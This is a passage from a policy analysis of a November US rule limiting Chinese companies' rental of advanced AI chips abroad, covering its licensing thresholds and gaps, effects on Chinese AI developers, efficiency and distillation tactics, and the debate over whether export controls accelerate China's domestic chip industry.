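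Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress (IFP) projected that Chinese companies would have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a separate estimate for all of China's computing power, including rentals, which is also about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

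These figures are broadly consistent. If 1 million H100-equivalents are 30% of the total, Chinese companies have about 3.3 million altogether, well within ChinaTalk's range. The Oracle cluster is harder to reconcile with them, because 250,000 B300s equal about 950,000 H100s measured by TPP, which would leave almost none of the 1 million for other rentals. Either the cluster is smaller or later than expected, or IFP's estimate for 2026 is too low.

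IFP's projection also suggests that the rule could make China lose more future growth than existing capacity. The extra 1.8 million H100-equivalents expected in 2027 have about as much computing power as 470,000 B300s, which is at least twice Huawei's probable output in 2026.

### What the November rule requires

BIS still regulates the delivery of chips, and it did not declare that renting them out is an export. But a supplier now needs a license to deliver chips to a data center if it knows that the center will give companies headquartered in China, or their foreign subsidiaries, access to a "significant" amount of computing power. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its 2009 position without completely overturning it.

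BIS reviews these applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban, though BIS could use it as one.

The license requirement can also apply after delivery. If a data center in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents them to Alibaba, the owner or operator needs a license for the change of use. Morrison Foerster points out that building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the requirement, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content doesn't apply.

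Data centers that already served Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a cloud company, which has to keep buying new chips to stay competitive.

There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media company shows its users. ByteDance and Alibaba both run very large ones. The same chips can often train language models too, so BIS will have to trust the data center operator's account of how they are used or find a way to check it.

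### How large a rental needs a license

The threshold is a combined TPP of 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) compares the new threshold with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let most countries import chips with a total TPP of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s, over three years. The new threshold is 1.5% of that, and a customer using newer chips reaches it with just 200 B300s.

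760 H100s are too few to train a leading model. DeepSeek's two-month training run for V3, on 2,048 H800s, would have taken more than five months with 760 of those chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take over ten years. But 760 H100s are enough for many experiments, for adapting an existing model, or for running one for a moderate number of users.

A customer might try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of several data centers. To prevent this, BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Any group of sites that trained one model together would probably count as linked. Inference is harder to control, because each site can run its own copy of a model without exchanging anything with the others.

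### Licenses for five more countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting other senior officials. The exemption for American companies depends on monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption covers only this country-based requirement, so Oracle would still need a license for a large cluster serving ByteDance.

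These examples assume that the data center has no other Chinese customers:

| Owner and location | Customer | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| American, in Malaysia | American company | No, if the reports are filed |
| American, in Malaysia | Chinese company renting 5,000 H100s | Yes |
| Malaysian, in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | Yes |
| Japanese, in Japan | Chinese company renting 5,000 H100s | Yes |
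| Japanese, in Japan | Chinese company renting 500 H100s | No |
| American, in Texas | Chinese company renting 5,000 H100s | Apparently not |

Some news summaries got these details wrong. The 90-day period applies only to existing services, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) said the whole rule would take effect in 90 days. The rule applies to data centers anywhere abroad, based on where their customers have their headquarters, but Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) placed the affected data centers in countries under an arms embargo. The main requirement is a license, though data centers also have to investigate their customers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, said that data centers would have to identify their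 end users.

### The first effects

The rule disrupted new projects within days. Kok and colleagues cite a Maybank analyst who said at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. Bankers also paused work on a proposed $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, the loan would buy about 9,600 chips. Even if they were H200s, they would exceed the threshold more than twelve times over.

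Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on November 18 that the loss of access "sets everyone back in China". The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centers.

These signs of trouble concern future capacity. Until the 90 days run out, Chinese companies can probably keep using most of the chips they already rent, and BIS could license some of those rentals after that. The effect on existing capacity may not be clear until spring 2027.

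### Remaining gaps

The rule's most obvious gap is data centers in the United States. BIS wrote that the rule applies to data centers "wherever located", but it requires a license only for exports and for transfers abroad, and selling Nvidia chips to a data center in Texas is neither. A Chinese company could therefore apparently still rent those chips, though US authorities could more easily monitor or stop the arrangement there than in Malaysia.

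Chinese developers can also benefit from American chips without renting any. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that data centers equipped with American chips help Chinese models spread. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so an American or European cloud company can run the models for its own customers. The developer gains users abroad and keeps its own scarce chips for other work.

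Enforcement will be difficult. The rule covers indirect access, but a Chinese company could rent through a reseller whose owners are hard to trace. Renting also leaves the chips in place, so investigators can't detect it by looking for missing ones. Very large clusters are easier to watch, since they need a lot of electricity and few companies can build them.

It is also unclear how strictly the US government wants to enforce the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticized the Commerce Department for acting too late against Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The new rule originated in the Treasury and the National Security Council, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's outlet, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Rhodium Group's *Recursive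 Self-Denial*, published on December 2, expects the United States to land somewhere between enforcing its controls robustly and bargaining with them. Case-by-case licensing would make bargaining easy, because officials could approve more rentals without changing the rule.

### Disputes over past and future deployments

Data center operators don't know how BIS will treat what they did before November. BIS describes the rule as a "logical extension" of the existing license requirement for chips intended "for" Chinese-headquartered companies. If a Malaysian operator bought chips to rent to ByteDance, BIS might argue that they were "for" ByteDance all along. The operator could answer that BIS had said since 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about past deployments "contestable".

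BIS guidance from May 2026 let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using their chips. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), noted that the guidance didn't define the term. An operator with Chinese customers therefore can't be sure it qualifies.

Morrison Foerster suggests that companies use the public comment period to address the threshold and how BIS adds up linked data centers. Malaysian and Singaporean operators have another reason to object, since they need a license for chips that a nearby American competitor can import without one. Industry and US partners also protested the AI Diffusion Rule.

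This time, BIS has warned host governments in advance that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. Ignoring that warning would hurt countries that want to build more data centers.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle part of the legal question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in 2025. The House has passed it, but the Senate has not. It is not among the three chip measures reported to be in the defense bill released on December 8.

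The act would let BIS regulate remote use of chips as well as their delivery. That would give the November rule a stronger legal basis and might allow BIS to cover data centers in the United States. BIS could still decide how strictly to use the power, but a later administration would find it harder to return to the 2009 position and argue that export law doesn't cover remote access at all.

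## What the shortage of computing power does to Chinese AI companies

A company that loses rented chips can usually still train its next model, but training will take longer. This formula gives the time:

days = operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × 86,400)

Suppose a model takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about five times as many as Huawei's Pangu Ultra. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the training run achieves 40% of that speed, 10,000 H100s would finish it in about 145 days, while 3,000 would take about 480. In those 480 days, a competitor with 10,000 chips could train three such models.

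### Three uses for the same chips

Even a company with 10,000 H100s can face the longer wait. If half the chips serve users and a fifth run experiments, only 3,000 are left for the main training run.

Experiments use a lot of computing power because researchers test many ideas on smaller models before a large training run, and most of the ideas fail. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, most of it on experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. Chinese developers have less computing power to spare for experiments. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that delivering existing products took most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to next-generation research.

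Running a popular product can use as much computing power as training a model. Tencent's WorkBuddy, an AI assistant for office work, processes more than 100 trillion tokens a day, according to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a commentary on Tencent's November earnings call. If its models average 10 billion active weights, and each active weight takes two operations per token, WorkBuddy would need about 2 × 10²⁴ operations a day and would match the training run above in 25 days. Much of the text is repeated, so the system can reuse earlier results, but even if it calculated only a tenth of the tokens afresh, it would match the training run in about eight months.

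### Companies with their own data centers

Alibaba buys foreign chips, rents some abroad and designs its own through T-Head, but it has complained about shortages for years. In November 2023 it cancelled a plan to spin off its cloud business, citing uncertainty caused by the US chip rules. Two years later, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that Alibaba couldn't install servers fast enough to keep up with demand.

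Alibaba is spending heavily to catch up. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports capital spending of 50.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, 60% more than a year earlier. Part of the increase paid for higher component prices rather than extra computing power. Wu said Alibaba might lower its target of building more than 20 gigawatts of data centers worldwide by 2032, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. Wu expects cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% in the next fiscal year, compared with 53% in the latest quarter.

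Wu is more optimistic about Alibaba's own chips. In Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026), Wu says that Alibaba is already training the next Qwen model on them and that they should fully support very large training runs by early 2027. T-Head will probably supply most of the company's new AI chips after 2027, but this is far from certain because it will have to compete with Huawei for manufacturing capacity and memory.

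In May 2025, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. In November 2026, he told investors that the new US rule would affect training and that the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model might take longer. Tencent had been releasing a major version about every two months, most recently Hy4 on November 4, and 卫夕指北 says the market had expected the next one around the end of the year.

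Tencent expects to be short of the chips it needs for training, but it has chips to spare for some other purposes. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, said the company could run inference efficiently on a surprisingly small number of domestic chips. Tencent has also begun renting out more computing power, and its revenue from GPU rentals rose by over 30% in a quarter.

ByteDance is private and doesn't hold earnings calls, so less is known about its needs. It buys chips in China and also relies on very large clusters abroad, including the one it rents from Oracle. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend about 160 billion yuan in 2026, more than half of it on AI processors. It may have the most rented capacity to lose of the large companies, although the US rule's exception for recommender systems should protect some of it.

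Baidu relies more on its own Kunlun chips. In May 2025, Shen Dou, the head of its cloud business, told investors that Baidu could build strong applications even without the most advanced chips. That is probably true, but it doesn't mean Baidu can match the best American models.

### Why startups are more exposed

Benjamin Ho of Maybank, quoted by Kok and colleagues, expects fierce competition for computing power inside China. Ho considers Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba best placed because they invested early in domestic data centers and hardware. Startups such as Moonshot and MiniMax are the most vulnerable, since they may have to rent computing power from those three companies, which sell competing models. A large company can also move chips between its businesses or pay for computing power years in advance.

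Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, had to suspend new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026. The company says it will devote all available computing resources to existing subscribers (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions*). K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100s, and answering questions takes additional memory.

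Export controls only partly explain why Moonshot halted new subscriptions. *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, quotes the analyst Lian Jye Su, who thought the main reason was probably that Moonshot hadn't anticipated K3's popularity. American companies also run short of computing power after popular launches, but they can add Nvidia's newest chips without asking two governments for permission.

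The November rule is a greater threat to Moonshot. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information that the vast majority of Moonshot's Nvidia chips were abroad and were vital to training K3. The company has scrapped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At the late-November market price of $7.19 per chip per hour, that money would have been enough to rent nearly 2,400 B300s for a year. At 40% utilization, they could have finished the training run above in about eight months.

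According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot is now looking for computing capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. A European data center would still need a US license to rent Moonshot a large cluster.

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has been on the Entity List since January 2025. It has the clearest delay, although its own data center with Chinese chips, now partly in operation, should make it less exposed than Moonshot. According to the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. One source attributed the delay partly to American companies' efforts to stop Chinese developers from copying their models' answers. The chip restrictions could push the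 release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Zhipu released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. A smaller model is also easier to serve when chips are scarce.

DeepSeek has Nvidia chips for training and uses Huawei's for inference. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek has since used prices to ration its service. In May 2026 it made a 75% discount on its V4 models permanent, but in late June it announced surcharges for busy hours (Jiang, *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). The peak rate would be double the normal one, according to DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026). This gives customers with less urgent work a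 reason to wait for quieter hours, when the same chips would otherwise be idle.

A larger price increase followed in August. Moon (2026), in *DeepSeek's AI Models Are About To Cost Four Times More*, reported the announcement, and TMTPost's *DeepSeek涨价，“价格屠夫”梁文锋“收刀”* suggested that a tighter supply of computing power was the cause. A fourfold increase would undo a 75% discount, so DeepSeek may also have decided that the discount was a mistake.

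MiniMax rents much of its computing power and has less cash than the big companies, so it faces many of the same risks as Moonshot. Its published research focuses on training and running models cheaply.

### Getting more out of each chip

Chinese developers have responded to the shortage by reducing the computation each model requires. Most of their leading models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek's V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights. A conventional model of the same size would need 18 times as many calculations. The real reduction is smaller, because the conventional model would probably be more capable. V3 also still needs enough memory to hold all its weights.

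DeepSeek has since taken this further with V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion weights and uses about 8 billion per token when reading and 16 billion when writing, according to Dolphin Research's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026). Using fewer weights for reading suits programming tasks, in which a model may read a lot of code to change a few lines.

Low-precision arithmetic also saves computing power. DeepSeek did most of V3's training calculations on 8-bit numbers, which made them up to twice as fast. In its tests, this changed training error by less than 0.25%. The total saving was less than half because some steps still needed more precise numbers.

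DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, or 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours at $2 each. This figure covers only the official training run, though people often misread it as the cost of developing the model. It leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, which have to share the same scarce chips.

Compressed attention shrinks the KV cache, the record that a model keeps of each conversation. DeepSeek's models store only a short summary of each earlier token. Here is what three models would need for a conversation of 200,000 tokens:

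| Model | Memory per token | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 516 KB | 103 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 70 KB | 14 GB |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (2026) | 0.89 KB | 0.2 GB |

The first two figures come from a 2025 paper by DeepSeek's engineers and the third from Dolphin Research. The Llama conversation wouldn't fit in an H100's 80 GB of memory, even without the model itself. Compression matters especially for Chinese companies because they are short of HBM. *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the latest DeepSeek model uses only a quarter of the HBM, presumably compared with its predecessor, but still has trouble with hallucinations (invented facts) in longer tasks.

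Developers have also found ways to train models with less computing power. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), from Moonshot, reports that a new method for adjusting a model's weights needed only about 52% as many operations as the standard method to reach the same result. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the model's reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s, which cost about $535,000 to rent. That figure excludes the cost of training the underlying model.

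Developers can combine these methods, but they can't multiply the savings together, because several of the methods reduce the same work. DeepSeek and Moonshot published their methods, so American companies can use them too, and a company with ten times as many chips can apply the same savings to ten times as much computing power.

### Learning from American models

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and often the reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar text. Companies do this legitimately with their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

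Training a model on another model's output can save a great deal of reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computing power. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared the two methods on a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba. The model solved 47% of the problems in a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on examples generated by R1.

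Distillation can't replace the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns language and facts from much more text. Constantin reports that in September 2026, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, the answers would total about 46 billion tokens, or about 0.3% as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. These answers are still valuable because they show a model how to solve difficult problems.

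American companies are making distillation harder. According to Parekh, Chinese researchers say OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Anthropic's Claude Fable models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. OpenAI has accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

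OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, so their accounts don't establish how much Chinese models depend on distillation. Researchers at DeepSeek gave a more informative estimate in October, according to The Information. They put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about three to six months, and thought it could grow to nine months, an increase of three to six months, if distillation became impossible.

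### How far behind Chinese models are

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to compare models with publicly available weights to closed ones. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was larger, at six to seven months.

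These gaps look remarkably small next to the difference in chip production. China will probably make only 4% to 5% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American-designed chips will provide. A simple calculation helps to explain this. Epoch AI has estimated that leading developers use at least four times as much computing power for training each year, and that better methods cut the amount needed for a given result by about two thirds a year. Together, these are worth a twelvefold increase in computing power each year. If two developers use equally good methods and both grow at this rate, the one with less computing power lags by:

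months behind = 12 × log(leader's advantage) ÷ log(12)

| Leader's advantage in training compute | Lag |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months |
| 5 times | 8 months |
| 10 times | 11 months |
| 20 times | 14 months |

Even a twentyfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of little more than a year. But a three-month gap corresponds to a twofold advantage, so Chinese developers are doing better than their country's chip output alone would imply. Besides domestic chips, they have imported, smuggled and rented ones, and a developer can concentrate its best chips on a single model, while American companies use many of theirs to serve customers. Distillation and published research also let Chinese developers skip some of the experiments that the leaders paid for.

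Another explanation is that benchmarks miss some of the gap:

- **Capacity.** Kimi K3 ranked first for designing web pages and apps on Arena, a site where models compete, in the same week that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers. A benchmark needs to run a model only a limited number of times.
- **Breadth.** In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company's researchers acknowledged that their model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because they had trained it with less computing power.
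- **Targeted training.** Dolphin Research found that an October update to V4.1-Flash greatly improved its programming but brought no clear gain on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. A developer can do well in the most popular tests while remaining weaker elsewhere.
- **Unreleased models.** Comparisons of public models leave out stronger ones that American companies are using internally or still testing.

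The difference between Raschka's and Epoch AI's results may partly reflect this, since cybersecurity tests measure a narrower and less commonly advertised skill.

### What companies and analysts expect in 2027

People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027 instead of early in the year. Moonshot may lose only part of its access, because the US government could license some rentals.

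Several forecasters also expect the national gap to widen. Tao cites a CNBC report that restrictions on Nvidia chips and distillation could widen it through 2027. Ho thinks that new Chinese models will appear "significantly" more slowly and that the problem will get worse in the coming months. If American training compute grows fourfold in a year and Chinese training compute only doubles, the American advantage doubles, which adds about three months to the lag by the simple calculation above.

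Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, raised this concern in January 2026, when he said that "the gap is actually widening" (GovCon Wire, *US Rules Create Chip Bottleneck for China’s AI Push*, 2026). Six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was competing with the best American models on some tests, but Moonshot trained it with the rented chips that it may now lose. The shortage could also drive away some of the companies' researchers. A researcher at a leading Chinese company told The Information that he and many colleagues were considering leaving AI training.

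Domestic chips could limit the damage. Alibaba expects its own chips to be ready in early 2027 for its largest training runs, and DeepSeek reportedly plans to start training a leading model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT as early as the end of 2026. Dolphin Research doesn't expect results from DeepSeek's training until after 2027, and thinks the full effect won't be clear until 2028. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst quoted by Tao, expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to last "for quite some time", but thinks China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI affordable.

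## Whether the controls hold China back or speed up its own industry

Chinese AI companies are short of computing power, as the US government intended. But the shortage also leads them to buy more from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which gain revenue and experience. Both sides of the debate accept much of this but disagree about which effect is larger and how long each will last.

### The case for each side

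Supporters of the controls see computing power as America's one clear advantage. McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, AI applications and electricity generation. He expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia through 2027, even with generous assumptions about Huawei's production. The Institute for Progress makes a similar case. If they are right, the controls could succeed by keeping China behind while AI is advancing fastest, even if China catches up in the 2030s.

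Feith, of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that Chinese companies complain about shortages and go to great lengths to smuggle chips, which would make little sense if good domestic chips were plentiful. Feith also notes that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable export controls. Feith therefore argues that China would still build its own chip industry if the controls were loosened, and that loosening them would "subsidize it".

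Nvidia argues that the controls give Huawei customers and scale. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell of CSIS, another Washington think tank, explain how this could happen. For decades, China's government pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were generally better. The controls made foreign supplies unreliable, so companies now have their own reasons to buy Chinese chips. The R Street Institute, which favors free markets, goes further, saying the controls "created" the rapid growth of China's toolmakers.

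Geopolitical Monitor argues that the controls delay a Chinese alternative to American AI chips but also make one inevitable, partly because the US government keeps changing the rules. A company that could buy H20s one month and not the next can't safely plan around them.

### Self-reliance was already the policy

In 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules, China's government set out to build a complete chip industry. Its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, set a target for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of the chips used in the country by 2025. According to CSIS, they provided about 30%. Chinese factories bought few Chinese machines because they could buy better ones abroad.

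So the controls did not create the goal. They may have helped with adoption, which was the part the government had struggled with.

Feith's comparison with solar panels supports the view that China can succeed without controls, but it doesn't explain why chips have been harder. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that Naura makes machines for producing both solar panels and chips, and attributes the greater difficulty with chips to the much greater complexity of the tools. It also describes how the American carmaker Tesla worked closely with Chinese suppliers after 2018. Foreign companies can therefore strengthen local ones as well as take their customers, which weakens the argument that open sales would have held China's industry back.

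### What the government has spent

The Big Fund, the state's chip investment fund, has had three rounds. The first raised 139 billion yuan in 2014 and the second 204 billion in 2019. The third, in May 2024, was about as large as the first two combined, at 344 billion yuan, or $47.5 billion according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. The three rounds total 687 billion yuan, so MERICS's figure for the fund's investments is probably the amount raised, and the fund may not have spent all of it yet.

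Local governments have added their own money. Shivakumar and colleagues put public funding since 2014–15 at about $150 billion, nearly three times the $52.7 billion in the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Geopolitical Monitor gives an estimate of 220 billion yuan (about $33 billion) for the memory maker CXMT alone. That money helped CXMT become a major DRAM maker, though the company still struggles with HBM.

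Other projects failed completely. HSMC, a company in Wuhan, promised a 128-billion-yuan factory that would make chips at 14 nm and then 7 nm. It ran out of money in 2020 without selling a chip. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2022 that at least six large chip projects had failed in three years, after spending at least $2.3 billion, much of it from governments. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip group, defaulted on its bonds in 2020. In July 2022, Chinese investigators announced a corruption inquiry into the Big Fund's head, Ding Wenwu.

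These failures came before the October 2022 rules, when a new factory had to compete with good foreign chips for customers. A similar factory might find buyers more easily today. It is hard to know how much money has been wasted since, because local governments rarely publicize their failures.

### Quotas, orders and Huawei's network

The Chinese government also requires chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity to buy at least half of the equipment for it from Chinese suppliers, according to R Street Institute. A factory can't meet that quota with lithography machines, so it has to buy Chinese tools for steps such as etching, deposition and cleaning. This gives the toolmakers practice, but the factory may get lower yields while the tools improve.

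In 2024, China's industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Provinces have plans too. Zhejiang said in January 2026 that it aimed to design and make 7 nm to 3 nm chips within five years, which looks very ambitious without EUV machines.

Huawei coordinates much of the work. American Affairs describes a network of roughly 2,000 companies around it, along with about 30 organizations working on advanced lithography. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that the network was working toward more than 70% self-sufficiency in chips, according to The Cipher Brief.

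A toolmaker in this network can test a machine with a customer that badly needs it to work. The arrangement is less attractive to Huawei's competitors, such as Cambricon, because Huawei's priorities may determine which suppliers get help and which companies get scarce capacity. American Affairs calls this a central difficulty for the government, which wants Huawei to lead without depriving the rest of the industry of those resources.

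### Did the controls cause the growth?

Chinese toolmakers have gained market share since the controls tightened. R Street Institute reports that one of the world's 20 largest chip equipment companies was Chinese in 2022 and four were by 2025, when Naura ranked fifth. The timing fits the argument that the controls helped Chinese toolmakers grow.

Comparing China's chip industry before and after the controls can mislead. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the controls began, and demand for AI chips would have soared without any export rules. Some achievements also began before the controls. R Street Institute cites AMEC's place in TSMC's 5 nm production as a sign of progress, but TSMC introduced that process in 2020. The controls also can't explain most of the 9.8% fall in China's chip output in 2022, because they were issued in October.

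Reactions to a single new rule are more informative. After the November 2026 restrictions on overseas data centers, leading Chinese model developers indicated they would adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster, according to a brokerage report cited in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026). Shares in several suppliers rose the daily limit of 20%. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Tao, said a long halt in H200 shipments could also speed up the switch to Chinese chips.

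This is good evidence that controls increase demand for Chinese chips, but it is weaker evidence about supply. An investor told Yicai Global that the market expected monthly capacity for Huawei's newest chips to rise from tens of thousands to more than 100,000. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 already implies about 90,000 Ascend 950s a month, so reaching 100,000 would be a small increase. The investor also mentioned several hundred thousand a month, but Huawei would need far more memory to make that many.

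### What the econometric studies found

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of the controls by comparing companies on the Entity List with similar companies that are not:

effect = change at listed companies − change at unlisted companies

If listed companies raise their research spending from 10% to 13% of revenue while unlisted ones go from 10% to 11%, the estimated effect is 2 percentage points.

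The results conflict. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that listing raised companies' research and development (R&D) intensity by 16.58% the following year, partly because they received more subsidies. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) finds that listed companies also applied for more patents. But *Technological Decoupling?* (2024) finds fewer and lower-quality patents at targeted companies, mainly because they worked less with American inventors. These declines were smaller at companies that already had many patents.

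R&D intensity, usually measured as R&D spending divided by revenue, can rise without any increase in research if revenue falls. When Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, an unchanged research budget would have raised its R&D intensity by 40%. Patent counts can also rise without more research, since a company can file more applications to qualify for subsidies.

Comparing listed companies with unlisted ones may be misleading, because BIS doesn't choose companies at random and may list the ones it expects to grow. Listing a company also affects unlisted companies when it replaces its foreign suppliers with them. If these new suppliers then spend more on research, the method will underestimate the total effect.

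These studies also can't settle the argument about AI chips. They measure what happens to listed companies, and Zhang and colleagues' data end in 2022. The October 2022 rules applied to the whole country, so there is no unaffected group of Chinese companies to use for comparison. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) describes the existing evidence on even the financial effects of listing as limited.

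### Would open sales have slowed Huawei?

The answer depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or chips. It is currently short of chips. Its prices rose during 2026 and buyers faced long waits, so a moderate supply of Nvidia chips would probably have reduced Huawei's prices and profits before it reduced the number of chips Huawei sold.

The chip sales most likely to hurt Huawei are also the ones that would help Chinese AI developers most. McGuire considered a case in which Nvidia sold 3 million H200s to China in 2026. Those chips would have had as much computing power as about 790,000 B300s, more than three times what Huawei will probably produce this year. A supply that large could have taken Huawei's customers, but it would also have greatly relieved the shortage at Chinese AI companies.

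China's government might not have allowed such sales anyway. When the United States licensed the H200, Beijing let in only a small number. McGuire had thought China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, but its continued resistance to the H200 suggests that China also wants to protect domestic chips. Tech Policy Press argues that Chinese agencies often oppose returning to American suppliers because they see more benefit in ending the dependence. If the controls led the agencies to this view, relaxing the controls now may not change it.

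The effect of removing controls also depends on which ones the United States removes. Restrictions on Nvidia's chips increase demand for Huawei's, while restrictions on lithography machines and memory limit how many Huawei can make. The United States could lift the restrictions on Nvidia's chips and keep the others, which is roughly what it did with the H200.

Without any of the controls, including the 2020 rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei could probably be designing chips for TSMC's 3 nm process by now, since it was already using the 5 nm process in 2020. Its AI chips would be much better, but SMIC would be without its most important customer for advanced chips, and Chinese toolmakers would have had fewer orders. The controls have probably hurt China's chip designers while helping some of its manufacturers and toolmakers.

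Nobody can observe how China would have fared in the AI boom without the controls. Estimates of Huawei's output can show how far behind the company is, but not where it would otherwise have been. Nor can anyone know whether Beijing would have introduced its quotas anyway, perhaps a few years later.

### What the controls cost American companies

Selling less in China leaves American companies with less money for research. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), a study for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, models a complete break with China, which would be much more drastic than the present controls. It estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. South Korean companies would gain $21 billion of those sales and mainland Chinese companies only $9 billion.

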